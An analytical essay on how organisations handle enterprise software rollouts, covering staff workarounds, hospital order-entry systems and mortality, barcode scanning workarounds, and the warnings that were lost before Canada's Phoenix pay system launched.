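*Routines as Shock Absorbers During Organizational Transformation* (2016) examined mismatches between the ERP system and NASA's routines for purchasing and project management, and concluded that incomplete local control had made greater control possible across the agency. Staff could adjust their routines around the system, which kept the rollout stable. If NASA had insisted on full conformity everywhere from the start, it might have ended up with less integration.

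These findings don't necessarily contradict GAO's, because the auditors asked whether program managers could get the data they needed, while the researchers asked whether the agency became more integrated over several years. But the managers' problem seems to have lasted until at least July 2007, when GAO published *Business Modernization* with the subtitle "NASA Must Consider Agencywide Needs".

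### Workarounds that improve the data

The best case for workarounds comes from a chemical company. In *Explaining the Influence of Workarounds on Effective Use*, Li, Haake and Mueller (2017) studied a division they call CeCo, whose global management required staff to use one system for forecasting demand. The system produced monthly forecasts, sales representatives checked them with customers, and planners used the checked forecasts to tell the factories what to make. Many users thought the system was flawed. One sales representative called its statistical forecasts "really a disaster", and another said they missed the well-known drop in demand every July and August.

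CeCo had looked into customizing the system and found that it would take at least a year. Staff instead built tools around it in Excel, Microsoft Access and the statistics package R. One tool dealt with errors in the customer and product records. Business staff had been emailing corrections to a few expert users, who uploaded them, but the emails were sometimes wrong and the experts didn't have time to check them all. They hired a software company to build an Access database in which staff could correct the records themselves, using menus that stopped them from changing the records of customers who weren't theirs. One expert said that this improved the quality of the data automatically.

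Another tool compared the forecasting system's list of locations with the list in the company's ERP system. The experts had tended to leave mismatches alone until a planner complained, but the new database showed them which entries needed updating. This workaround made faults easier to see, whereas PubOrg's extra lines made them harder to see.

The main difference is that CeCo's management knew about the tools. The corrections also went back into the official system, so other people benefited from them. But the case doesn't show that workarounds usually turn out this well, because Li and colleagues deliberately studied ones that management had endorsed or at least tolerated. They conducted eleven interviews with eight people. One of the researchers spent nine months in CeCo's central IT support, helping staff with the planning process, so he was not a neutral observer.

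Some managers are less accommodating. *Adopted Globally but Unusable Locally* (Davison, Wong and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 29 employees at a Hong Kong warehouse belonging to Scatex, a pseudonym for a global company with nearly 200,000 staff. In 2010, Scatex's headquarters decided that every location should use the same ERP software. The warehouse's manager said the Hong Kong office had resisted for years because the software didn't suit local conditions, and that the global project team firmly rejected these objections. The new system went live in November 2016, and the company removed the old one. Staff then built shadow systems, unofficial tools that did what the official one couldn't.

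Here the staff noticed the problem before go-live and reported it to people with the power to act, but failed to persuade them. In fairness to headquarters, each site had previously chosen its own software, and a project team that accepted every claim to be a special case would never have standardized anything. Davison and colleagues argue that thoughtful non-compliance can serve a company and its customers better than unthinking compliance, and they note that medical staff also work around electronic records that obstruct their work. But if the shadow systems kept deliveries moving, headquarters may well have concluded that its decision had been right.

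*Conform or Workaround?* is one of the few studies to measure whether workarounds help. It studied 228 employees in 57 groups at a Chinese company and separated internal workarounds, such as reusing a field for another purpose, from external ones, such as doing the work in Excel. Employees who used the system as prescribed or used internal workarounds performed better at their jobs, while those who used external workarounds performed worse. A second survey, of 220 employees in 59 groups at a foreign multinational in China, had similar results.

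This seems inconsistent with the CeCo case, where the tools were all external. One possible explanation is that CeCo's staff put their results back into the official system. *Conform or Workaround?* doesn't treat such hybrids separately and leaves them to future research. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because an employee whose tasks fit the system badly may both turn to Excel and get less done. Taking Excel away would not help that employee.

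The kind of workaround that is better for an employee could be worse for anyone who relies on the data later. PubOrg's clerks used an internal workaround when they recorded credit card payments in a field meant for something else. This probably made them more productive, but it also put misleading data into the official record. An external spreadsheet may slow its owner down, but it leaves the official fields unchanged.

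### Resistance that training removes and resistance that lasts

*Institutional Logics and Pluralistic Responses to Enterprise System Implementation* (Berente, Lyytinen and colleagues, 2019) analyzes 26 such cases and distinguishes two reasons why people resist an enterprise system. In congruent resistance, the system's purpose fits the users' own, but they can't use it properly or it doesn't work well enough. Training them or improving the software can solve this, and they will eventually use the system as intended. In institutional resistance, the system's purpose conflicts with theirs, which is likely to end in lasting loose coupling or in people abandoning the system.

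The distinction matters because the wrong remedy wastes money and can hide the problem. Redesigning people's jobs is excessive if they resist because they never learned the software, but if they resist because the system serves somebody else's purpose, training will mostly make them better at working around it. Zeta's software developers, for example, understood databases well and still didn't want to track bugs in Notes.

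A manager can start by looking at who uses the workaround. If only beginners do, they probably need training. If experts use it too, training is unlikely to solve the problem, but this doesn't prove a conflict of purpose. For example, PubOrg's most capable users put part of a description in the comments because the line was too short, and a longer line would presumably have satisfied them.

The records people keep outside the system are also informative. Several of CeCo's spreadsheets contained the system's own data with the unnecessary columns removed, a need that better screens could meet. A private record that sorts the work into different categories than the system does is more worrying. A project team may need to know what it will cost to finish a component, while the accounts department needs to know what the agency spent in a given month. One system may be able to provide both, but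 one group will have to do extra work for the other's benefit.

It is hard to judge whether the program managers' resistance at NASA was congruent. GAO's account makes it look so, since NASA had left out their requirements and could have added them. Berente and Yoo saw contradictions between whole ways of working, which better software might not remove. Either explanation could account for the managers keeping their own data. NASA could have tested this by giving one program the data its managers had asked for and seeing whether they stopped keeping separate records.

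Even that test could mislead if managers were under pressure to pass it. Berente and colleagues found that people's response to a system depends on their relative power as well as whether the system suits their purposes. *Conform or Workaround?* found fewer workarounds of both kinds in groups that strictly enforced their norms. A manager who bans private spreadsheets may therefore see them disappear without solving anything, and will lose the easiest way to find out what the official system lacks.

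## Computerized ordering at three children's hospitals: similar software, different results

PubOrg and NASA each installed their ERP system once, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the software rather than the way managers introduced it. Comparing three children's hospitals comes closer to separating the two. Between 2002 and 2007, hospitals in Pittsburgh, Seattle and Stanford each replaced handwritten orders with a system from the same supplier, Cerner, and doctors at each one compared death rates before and after.

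With computerized physician order entry (CPOE), doctors order drugs, tests and treatments on a computer instead of on paper, and the software can warn them of problems such as an unusually large dose. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a later analysis that pooled studies of adult patients, found about half as many preventable drug injuries with CPOE as with paper.

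### Three counts of deaths

In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) set out to test whether CPOE reduced deaths among children transferred to Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh for specialized care. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) examined every admission to a 20-bed pediatric intensive care unit in Seattle. Longhurst and colleagues (2010) studied all nonobstetric patients at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital, and Friedman (2010) reported their results for Stanford.

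| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | October 2001 to March 2003 | October 2002 to December 2004 | January 2001 to April 2009 |
| Months before and after go-live | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 | 82 and 18 |
| Patients | 1,942 transferred children | 2,533 intensive care patients | 97,495 discharges |
| Mortality before | 2.80% | 4.22% | 1.01% |
| Mortality after | 6.57% | 3.46% | 0.72% |
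| Statistically significant? | Yes (P < 0.001) | No | Yes (P = 0.03, after adjustment) |

In Pittsburgh, 39 of 1,394 children died before go-live and 36 of 548 died after it. At the old rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died. Han and colleagues adjusted for other factors that affect a child's risk of death, and the odds of dying were still 3.28 times as high after go-live (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

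Seattle's decrease was small enough to be chance. Del Beccaro and colleagues also looked separately at the 284 children transferred from other hospitals, the group most like Pittsburgh's. Mortality in this group fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, also not a significant change. With only about 22 deaths in total, the study could easily have missed a modest increase. But if the odds of death had risen as much as they did in Pittsburgh, about 26% of the transferred children would have died after go-live, and the study would have been very unlikely to miss an increase that large.

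Mortality at Stanford fell by 20% after adjustment, which Longhurst and colleagues estimated as 36 fewer deaths over 18 months. The confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true improvement could have been close to zero.

### What changed at the bedside in Pittsburgh

Under the paper system, Pittsburgh's doctors could write orders for a child in shock who was still on the way from a smaller hospital. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, a letter responding to the study, point out that with CPOE, staff could not send an order until the child had arrived and been registered in the admitting system.

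The doctor then had to enter the orders, which took time away from treating the child. Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that a handwritten order took seconds, whereas a child coming into intensive care might require 10 to 20 clicks. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, put the time at several minutes per order.

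The system also sent the order to a nurse to activate before it went to the pharmacy, so the nurse had to go to a computer too, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). Carcillo said that if the child got worse in the meantime and needed a different drug, the doctor could be locked out of the record because a pharmacist was using it.

The last step was getting the drug, which a nurse had previously been able to take from an automated cabinet and make up right away. Now the nurse had to wait for the order to go through the system, and the hospital had moved dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one.

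Han and colleagues reported that before go-live, patients had generally received antibiotics and other drugs within the recommended times. After go-live, these delays meant that fewer than half received critical antibiotics and vasoactive infusions (drips that support blood pressure and circulation) on time.

Doctors and nurses could notice most of these problems on the first day, such as being unable to enter orders for a child due in ten minutes or no longer being able to take a drug from the cabinet. The rise in deaths was much harder to notice. Deaths among transferred children rose from about three a month to about seven after go-live, spread over many shifts and several parts of the hospital. Many of these children were very ill, so a doctor who lost one could rarely have known whether getting a drug sooner would have saved the child. Finding the increase required counting the deaths.

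Meanwhile, the figures that hospital leaders had most reason to watch looked good. The hospital had bought CPOE to reduce medication errors, and harmful drug events fell. All staff had attended a compulsory three-hour training session. *The introduction of computerized physician order entry and change management* (Upperman, Staley and Friend, 2005), an account of the Pittsburgh rollout, appeared in the same journal one issue before Han's paper. A US government patient-safety site summarizes it as a "successful implementation".

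Carcillo thought doctors should ideally have another way to get drugs in an emergency, but he expected a hospital to reply that in that case "we shouldn't have the system at all." He also doubted that administrators would stop using such an expensive system unless an agency made them.

The increase in deaths became public in December 2005, more than three years after the system went live, because critical care doctors had reviewed the records. The hospital's leaders knew about some of the practical problems much sooner, since they discussed them with the Seattle hospital before it went live in 2003.

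### How Seattle and Stanford prepared

Those discussions led to several changes, which Del Beccaro and colleagues considered essential to Seattle's result. Seattle built standard order sets, which saved time by letting doctors select a group of common orders together. It kept a way to get drugs outside the CPOE system in an emergency, as Carcillo had wanted. It also told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face, because a doctor who has typed an order can easily assume the nurse knows about it. Intensive care staff helped design and build the system.

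Stanford had more time and more examples to learn from. Longhurst described 18 months of planning in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010). During that time, the hospital ran the new system alongside the paper process before relying on it. It also wrote about 300 order sets and switched off many of the supplier's alerts, because doctors who see too many warnings stop reading them. Doctors received warnings about doses, the most common source of harm in children, while warnings about drug interactions went to pharmacists.

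Stanford also ran into Pittsburgh's registration problem. Staff couldn't register critically ill premature babies in the system fast enough to order their treatment, so the hospital made a small exception to full computerization and left those babies' orders on paper for six months.

Stanford's board of directors received a dashboard of 32 indicators for the project. Longhurst said in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that the hospital had included mortality because of what happened in Pittsburgh. The board could also compare how many doctors were using CPOE with how long patients waited for urgent drugs and test results. The time from ordering an urgent drug to giving it fell by 20%.

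Stanford went live across the whole hospital at once, so a slow switchover can't explain its success. Pittsburgh also changed over quickly, in six days, and Schneider and colleagues drew attention to that speed. The important difference may be how much testing a hospital does before the switch and what it allows staff to do when the system is too slow.

Judged by medication harm, the usual measure of success, Pittsburgh would have ranked above Stanford, even though more children died at Pittsburgh after the rollout and fewer died at Stanford. Harmful drug events fell at Pittsburgh but did not change significantly at Stanford, where they were already low. Slower treatment probably contributed to the deaths at Pittsburgh. Longhurst suspected that faster treatment was one reason for Stanford's improvement.

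### How far the three studies can be compared

Longhurst concluded that "it's not the software, it's how you implement it." This was a convenient conclusion for him, since he had led one of the more successful rollouts, but he also had outside evidence. In a simulation at 62 US hospitals, computerized ordering systems caught only half of the flawed orders that would have been fatal. The six best hospitals used six different suppliers, and some of those suppliers had also sold systems to the worst performers.

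Carcillo blamed the software more. He said its makers had designed it for general wards, and he didn't think it could work for patients who need many drugs quickly. Seattle's intensive care unit is limited evidence against this, because Seattle let staff bypass the software in the emergencies he was worried about.

The mortality figures have serious weaknesses. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), seven CPOE experts reviewed the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies and judged them "almost non-comparable" because of differences in design and implementation. Pittsburgh's study covered only transferred children, while Seattle's covered a whole intensive care unit and Stanford's nearly a whole hospital. The patients within one hospital may also change, and Frieden (2010) noted that the Stanford researchers accepted this as a possible explanation for their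 entire result.

Pittsburgh's period after go-live was also short, just the five months from November to March, while the 13 months before covered every season. Airway problems and infections were the most common reasons for transfer, and winter probably makes both worse. But the season can't easily explain the whole difference between the hospitals, because Seattle's first five months fell largely in winter too. Del Beccaro and colleagues compared those five months with the 13 before go-live, as Han had done, and mortality still tended downward.

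A short study period can also make a temporary problem look lasting. Longhurst said that Pittsburgh's increase came entirely from the first three months and that the hospital later reversed it. If so, the study overstates the system's long-term danger, but not the harm to the children admitted that winter.

Each hospital changed other things at the same time. Schneider and colleagues list five changes in Pittsburgh, only one of which was computerized ordering. Another, moving drugs to a central pharmacy, could also have been done with paper orders. Stanford introduced rapid response teams, a nursing residency and new intensive care staffing, any of which might have saved lives without computerized ordering.

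Nobody randomly assigned hospitals to a careful or a hasty rollout. A hospital that spends 18 months preparing may be better run in other ways, and its mortality might have fallen anyway. The later hospitals also had more experienced colleagues to ask and perhaps better software. MDedge, a medical news site, quotes Han and colleagues as writing that their design "precludes any statements regarding cause and effect". Longhurst likewise called Stanford's result a correlation.

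We therefore can't estimate how many deaths a better rollout would have prevented in Pittsburgh. But the comparison shows that a hospital could install this supplier's system without a large increase in deaths, even in intensive care. If CPOE caused the increase in Pittsburgh, the harm probably depended on how the hospital configured the system and rearranged the work around it. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* also found no change in mortality when an emergency department introduced CPOE.

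The evidence about delays is stronger than the evidence about deaths, because no control group is needed to show that a doctor who must wait for registration will order the first drug later. Seattle and Stanford both found ways to avoid such delays with the same supplier's product. How a hospital rolls out software therefore probably affects safety, though three hospitals are too few to show which precaution mattered most.

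In *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, Sutcliffe, Thomas and colleagues (2015) looked for such precautions across a larger group of studies of electronic prescribing for children. None of the three studies that found harm mentioned involving staff in the design. This fits the Seattle account, but Sutcliffe and colleagues say researchers often describe these systems poorly, so some of those hospitals may have consulted staff even though the studies don't mention it.

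### Barcodes on doorjambs and sleeves

The Seattle hospital gave its staff an official way to bypass the software. When a hospital doesn't provide one, nurses may invent their own, and the software may then record that they followed the rules when they didn't.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied a safety check that hospitals use at the last step, when a nurse gives a patient a drug. The nurse scans the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband. The software compares both with the patient's orders and raises an alarm if the drug, dose, time or patient is wrong. The check is valuable because hardly anyone can catch a mistake after that point.

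Between 2003 and 2006, the researchers watched and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings and analyzed the software's logs at five hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Some nurses printed extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them to doorjambs, supply closets, computer carts or the scanner. Others wore several patients' barcodes on their sleeves.

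Suppose a nurse scans a drug meant for one patient, scans that patient's spare barcode in the corridor, and then walks into the wrong room. Because the barcodes match, the software records the right drug for the right patient, and a manager who checked the log would see the same record that a proper scan produces. At PubOrg, by contrast, the extra lines on purchase orders looked odd to anyone who read them.

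Nurses could also override the check openly by giving a reason. In one month's logs from four of the hospitals, they did so for 10.3% of the drugs they gave and 4.2% of the patient checks. Managers could count these overrides but often couldn't tell from the logs what had caused them. In more than three quarters of the drug overrides that the researchers could classify, staff had reported only that the barcode wouldn't scan, not whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault.

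Most of the causes were mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and batteries died. Some carts were too big to fit into patients' rooms, so a nurse who took the scanner to the bedside couldn't see a warning on the cart's screen in the corridor. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because another label covered them, sometimes a reminder to scan the barcode. Nurses also skipped scanning the wristband to avoid waking a sleeping patient.

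The workarounds lasted even though their causes were, as Koppel and colleagues put it, "neither rare nor secret". Staff reported the causes frequently, the committees that oversaw the system discussed them routinely, and the suppliers knew about many of them. But oversight was spread over many units and services, and people had faith in the technology. Some reports led to repairs, and one hospital system replaced the batteries in all its machines. Koppel and colleagues doubted that more rules would help, and argued that following the policy should almost always be easier than working around it.

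Their study didn't measure harm, so it can't show how many patients received the wrong drug because of a workaround. The nurses knew researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. The barcode systems also did a lot of good despite the workarounds. Over one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to switch to a different drug or patient before going ahead.

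## Canada's Phoenix pay system: how warnings were lost on the way up

At the hospitals with barcode scanners, so many units shared responsibility for the system that reports of its faults often went unaddressed. Canada's government put three executives in charge of Phoenix, its new payroll software. Most of the warnings about Phoenix reached them, but they told the head of their department that everything was ready.

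Phoenix is the software that has paid Canada's federal employees since 2016. The government began the project in 2009 to replace a 40-year-old system that paid about $22 billion a year to 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that administers federal pay, hired IBM to customize PeopleSoft, a commercial pay package. In a second project at the same time, it moved the pay work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

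Pay advisers process changes to people's pay and correct mistakes. The government planned to eliminate about 1,200 of their positions and create 550 at Miramichi, 460 of them for pay advisers. It expected to save $70 million a year, mainly because each adviser would do more than twice as much work.

*Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The auditors interviewed officials in nine departments and agencies and analyzed the emails of ten senior executives. They knew how the project had ended, so hindsight bias is a risk here too. But several of the warnings they describe were formal documents delivered before the system went live.

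### A fixed budget and a shrinking system

In 2009 the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves spending, allowed $155 million to build and implement the software. In spring 2012 IBM said it would cost $274 million. The department did not consider asking the Treasury Board for more money. The three executives in charge, whom the auditors call the Phoenix executives, worked with IBM to cut the project down to fit the budget.

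The executives removed or deferred more than 100 important Phoenix functions, including retroactive pay. If a clerk filled in for a supervisor in March and the paperwork arrived in May, the government owed the clerk two months of extra pay, but Phoenix couldn't process the request. The executives planned to add the missing functions after all 101 departments had moved to Phoenix. Until then, far fewer advisers would have to do much of this work by hand. The executives did not check whether the savings were still realistic.

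The department also cut testing. It had listed 984 functions that pay advisers would need at launch. Auditors checked 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and the department hadn't retested them. It never tested Phoenix as a whole system, and the pay advisers hadn't finished their own final tests when it went live.

The department had planned to pilot Phoenix in one department while the old system continued to handle the real pay. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable. They could not reschedule it without delaying the launch, so they decided to launch without a pilot. The defects that stopped the pilot were probably the clearest warning of all, but the executives seem to have treated the cancellation as a scheduling problem.

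### Who gave the warnings

The warning from the Miramichi centre was that its advisers could handle fewer pay files than expected. Before centralization, an adviser handled 184 employees' files on average. The department expected this to rise to 200 at Miramichi and then to 400 with Phoenix. By July 2015 it knew that Miramichi's advisers could handle only about 150 each, largely because many were new to the job. The centre could therefore manage about 69,000 files, but it already had 92,000. Advisers were complaining of excessive workload and stress.

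The executives transferred another 92,000 files without hiring more advisers or lowering their expectations. Anyone could have seen the problem without technical knowledge of Phoenix, because to keep up, each adviser would have had to go from 150 files to 400 using software that lacked some of the functions they needed.

Departments gave some of their warnings through readiness checklists, which the project team compiled into dashboards. In January 2016, some departments wrote that their personnel data did not match the data in Phoenix, and that errors in data from the old pay system put hundreds of employees at risk of being paid incorrectly or not at all. The February dashboards still showed departments as ready. When auditors asked how the team had calculated some of the ratings, the department responsible for Phoenix couldn't explain. The auditors also found no evidence that it had helped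 other departments fix the problems they had listed.

Late in January, 14 departments and agencies, including some of the largest, told Public Services and Procurement Canada that they had significant concerns. These included poor training, the Miramichi centre's inability to process requests on time, and incomplete and unsuccessful testing.

Departments also complained to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which hired the consulting company Gartner in December 2015 to assess whether they were ready for Phoenix. On 11 February 2016 Gartner reported a critical risk that Phoenix might not pay people accurately and on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system in parallel, so that staff could compare the results. The Phoenix executives were invited to take part in the assessment but didn't until late January. They went live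 without considering Gartner's recommendations.

IBM had doubts too. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Report 1, Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), Beth Bell of IBM told senators that the executives had ruled out a delay. They told her Phoenix had to be fully live by April 2016 because the pay advisers had already received their notices.

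The plan had made any delay very expensive, which helps explain why the executives discounted so many warnings. The government had started to dismantle the old pay system before it had a working replacement, and the department told other departments' leaders that it lacked the money and advisers to keep the old system running. Each warning called for a delay, which would have meant asking the Treasury Board for more money. The executives had been cutting the project since 2012 to avoid that.

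### Why the deputy minister had no independent view

The deputy minister of Public Services and Procurement Canada, the civil servant who ran the department under its minister, was responsible for ensuring oversight of Phoenix. On paper, eleven committees oversaw the project, but a Phoenix executive or someone who reported to one chaired ten of them. The eleventh was an external advisory committee, and the executives relayed its advice to the deputy minister. Someone could disagree with the executives at many meetings without the deputy minister ever hearing about it.

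Two other sources could have given the deputy minister a separate view of Phoenix. One was the department's internal audit group, which is supposed to report directly to him. Departmental files mentioned four planned audits, but the group carried out none of them.

The other was a readiness review by an outside firm, S.i. Systems. The Phoenix executives had authority over the reviewers, helped write the interview questions, and approved the list of people to interview, all of whom worked on the project. An assessor whose client controls access can easily end up repeating the client's view, which is also a concern with independent assessors of AI companies. The reviewers did record serious concerns about contingency plans and security, but on 27 January they still concluded that Phoenix was ready to launch on schedule.

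Two days later, the executives and colleagues briefed more than 30 deputy ministers and associate deputy ministers from across the government. They acknowledged more than 100 outstanding defects but said there were manual solutions for them. They also assured the group that the departments' other concerns had been resolved or soon would be. The meeting was only advisory, so a deputy minister who doubted these assurances had no formal power to stop the launch.

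On 18 February the executives told their deputy minister that Phoenix was ready to go. They didn't tell him what Gartner had found, and the briefing documents mentioned none of the significant problems the executives knew about. The first 34 departments went live on 24 February and the other 67 on 21 April. The auditors found no document recording a decision to launch.

The auditors doubted whether the executives fully understood how bad the problems were, so it is hard to say whether the briefing was an example of the mum effect. It was if the executives knew that Phoenix would pay people wrongly and left that out. If they had persuaded themselves that manual solutions would be enough, the deaf effect was mainly to blame, and they told the deputy minister roughly what they believed, though he would have heard the same thing in either case.

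### Paycheques that went out on time and were wrong

Between the two waves, the executives checked only whether data had moved from the old system to the new one, according to Marie Lemay, who became deputy minister after the launch. In a hearing transcribed in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #138 for Government Operations and Estimates*, she said the project team's biggest fear was that the transfer would fail and paycheques wouldn't go out. The transfer worked, so the second wave went ahead by default.

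But they learned little from the transfer about whether Phoenix could handle changes to pay, such as overtime, a promotion or a new job. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada later calculated that about 30% of employees had errors in the pay issued on 6 April 2016, two weeks before the second wave. Some of those errors may have come from the overloaded Miramichi centre rather than the software. By 19 April 2017, the share of employees with errors had risen to 51%.

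By June 2017, over 494,500 pay requests were outstanding, and employees were owed or had to repay more than $520 million because of errors. Michael Ferguson, then the Auditor General, told a hearing that more than 150,000 people were waiting for the Miramichi centre to process a request.

Employees noticed this immediately because the amounts in their bank accounts were wrong. Yet Ferguson said the department took four months to recognize that the problems went beyond normal processing levels. A new pay system always produces some complaints, and Miramichi had a growing backlog before Phoenix arrived, so at first the department could have mistaken a failing system for a busy month. Signs of a serious fault are also hard to spot in a backlog of routine requests, a problem that recurred with fault tickets at US Veterans Affairs.

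The Australian state of Queensland had a similar payroll failure a few years earlier. Kelly McCauley, a committee member, said that officials there began to address it after the third pay run and brought in extra workers almost immediately. Ferguson agreed that they had recognized the problem very quickly. Canada's department had 550 pay staff at launch and eventually almost tripled that number, which removed much of the reason for replacing the old system.

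### Cost and status in 2026

Ten years after its launch, Phoenix still pays federal employees. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) reports a backlog of 206,000 transactions at the Miramichi centre in March 2026, down 412,000 from its January 2018 peak. Of the transactions still waiting, 92,000 were more than a year old. A new audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system*, uses a different count, which puts the backlog at 233,653 transactions in September 2025, affecting 133,619 employees.

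The department says that pay was 98.4% accurate on average at the end of 2025. If that is the share of correct paycheques, about 4,000 of the 250,000 employees the centre serves would still be paid incorrectly each payday. The department attributes most of the remaining errors to other departments and managers who enter information late or incorrectly. That may well be right, but the government chose a system in which a late form can cause an overpayment, and for years it lacked the staff to catch up.

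Estimates of Phoenix's total cost are around $5 billion. CJME, a Saskatchewan radio station, quotes the federal official Alex Benay as saying that taxpayers had probably spent about $5.1 billion on processing the backlog of errors. GPA's *[Canada] Report into Phoenix payroll disaster ten years on* (2026) reports a union's estimate of nearly $5 billion since 2017. The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)* gives $937.5 million for that year. About $166 million of this was for ordinary pay work that any system would need, which leaves roughly $771 million in other spending. PSAC, a federal employees' union, objected in *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix* to a Treasury Board recommendation to stop reporting these costs.

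The government is replacing Phoenix with Dayforce, at a preliminary cost of more than $4.2 billion. That figure leaves out important costs of moving departments to the new system. The first three organizations should go live in 2027 to 2028, after testing that was due to begin in summer 2026.

The auditors think the government is managing this project properly so far, but some of their worries recall Phoenix. The Treasury Board Secretariat has been slow to simplify the pay rules, so the department is paying for additions to Dayforce to handle the complicated ones. In January 2026 the department also shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid the expense of running two pay systems for so long. That aim is reasonable, but the shorter schedule leaves less time to act on what the first departments discover.

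### Did the culture of the public service cause it?

Ferguson thought his audit had shown how Phoenix failed but not why. The government already had risk policies, internal auditors and departmental audit committees, and none of them had stopped the launch. In his 2018 *Message from the Auditor General of Canada*, he blamed the federal government's culture.

Ferguson argued that ministers get little political credit for a payroll system. They set its budget and deadline early and want the savings quickly. In his view, deputy ministers, who change jobs often, keep their influence by carrying out a minister's wishes without raising difficulties. Three people served as deputy minister during the seven years of work on Phoenix, and the last had held the job for only about a year at launch. Ferguson wrote that the result was "an obedient public service that fears mistakes and risk" and is less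 able to tell its leaders hard truths.

He still blamed the executives for the project's failures and held the deputy minister accountable for the launch, which happened during his tenure. He also criticized the government that approved Phoenix without proper oversight and the one that launched it without asking enough questions.

Michael Wernick, the head of the public service, rejected the argument about culture when he appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts (2018). He called Ferguson's message an "opinion piece" with "sweeping generalizations" and no guidance on what to do. He cited international rankings, including one by the World Bank that put Canada's government in the 95th percentile for effectiveness. He considered the failure "entirely comprehensible", the result of several causes coinciding, which auditors and consultants had already listed.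 In his statement to the same committee a week later, *Message from the Auditor General*, Ferguson (2018) accepted that his message was an opinion and stood by it.

The rankings don't settle much, because a public service can be better than most and still handle bad news badly. Wernick's point about generalizations is stronger. If some 300 organizations share a culture, that culture can't by itself explain why one project failed. A committee member pointed out at the same hearing that the federal pension centre had successfully completed a major modernization, presumably under much the same culture. Phoenix was unusual in that all information went through three people and the advisers already had their notices. The culture might explain why nobody went around those three people, but this is hard to test from one case.

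Lemay gave a simpler explanation. She said the senior executives responsible (she counted two, the auditors three) had underestimated how complex the work was and how serious the early warnings were. She didn't believe anyone had acted with ill intent. She noted that Goss Gilroy, a consulting firm that reviewed the project for the government, had also called this underestimation a central failing.

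The committee sided more with Ferguson. It found it incomprehensible that so many known causes of failure had got past the government's controls. Its members were "appalled and angry" to learn that the executives' only penalty was losing their performance pay for the year of the launch. That penalty also came after the launch. In early 2016, the executives could expect immediate trouble if they delayed Phoenix, while trouble from launching it was still uncertain.

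### Research on bad news in software projects

Phoenix was unusually large, but researchers have found similar behavior in ordinary software projects. Mark Keil of Georgia State University and colleagues have studied it for more than twenty years through surveys and experiments in which people play a role in a fictional project.

*The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) surveyed project managers about how they report to their superiors. The managers biased 60% of their status reports, and the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. The paper also modeled managers' honest mistakes about how a project is going, and estimated that only 10% to 15% of the biased reports would be accurate, and only because a pessimistic bias happened to cancel out a mistake.

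These figures imply that about 40% of all reports are deliberately too optimistic. If a report passed through three managers who each had a 40% chance of making it more optimistic, it would reach the top without added optimism only about 22% of the time. The closest match to this in Phoenix is the step from the departments' checklists to the dashboards, where reports of mismatched data became a rating of "ready". The auditors don't say that anyone did this deliberately, and a badly designed formula could have had the same effect.

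In *"Why Didn't Somebody Tell Me?"* (2004), Keil, Smith and colleagues tested experimentally whether people's willingness to report that a project is in trouble depends on the organization's climate and on information asymmetry, meaning how much more the subordinate knows than the boss. Both mattered, and people were less willing to report when the boss was unlikely to find out any other way. The deputy minister was in this position on 18 February. If he had been getting the departments' checklists directly, the executives would have had good reason to raise the problems first.

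Keil, Im and Mähring (2007), in *Reporting Bad News on Software Projects*, also tested whether people report bad news more readily when they can blame someone else for it. They ran the same role-playing experiment in the United States and South Korea. The chance to shift blame made the American participants significantly more willing to report, but the effect among the Koreans was not significant. This may help explain why 14 Canadian departments complained about somebody else's system, while the executives did not tell their boss about the results of their own cuts.

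Other experiments deal with the deaf effect. Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, found that decision-makers were more inclined to continue a troubled project when the person reporting the trouble seemed less credible. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) found in *Collaborative Partner or Opponent* that managers were more likely to listen to a messenger they saw as a partner than to one they saw as an opponent. Gartner was a well-known firm, so credibility was probably not its main problem. But it was working for the Treasury Board Secretariat, and the project's executives could easily have seen it as an inspector from head office. The Miramichi advisers were insiders, but they may have lacked credibility because many were new to the job, and managers often put complaints from new staff down to inexperience.

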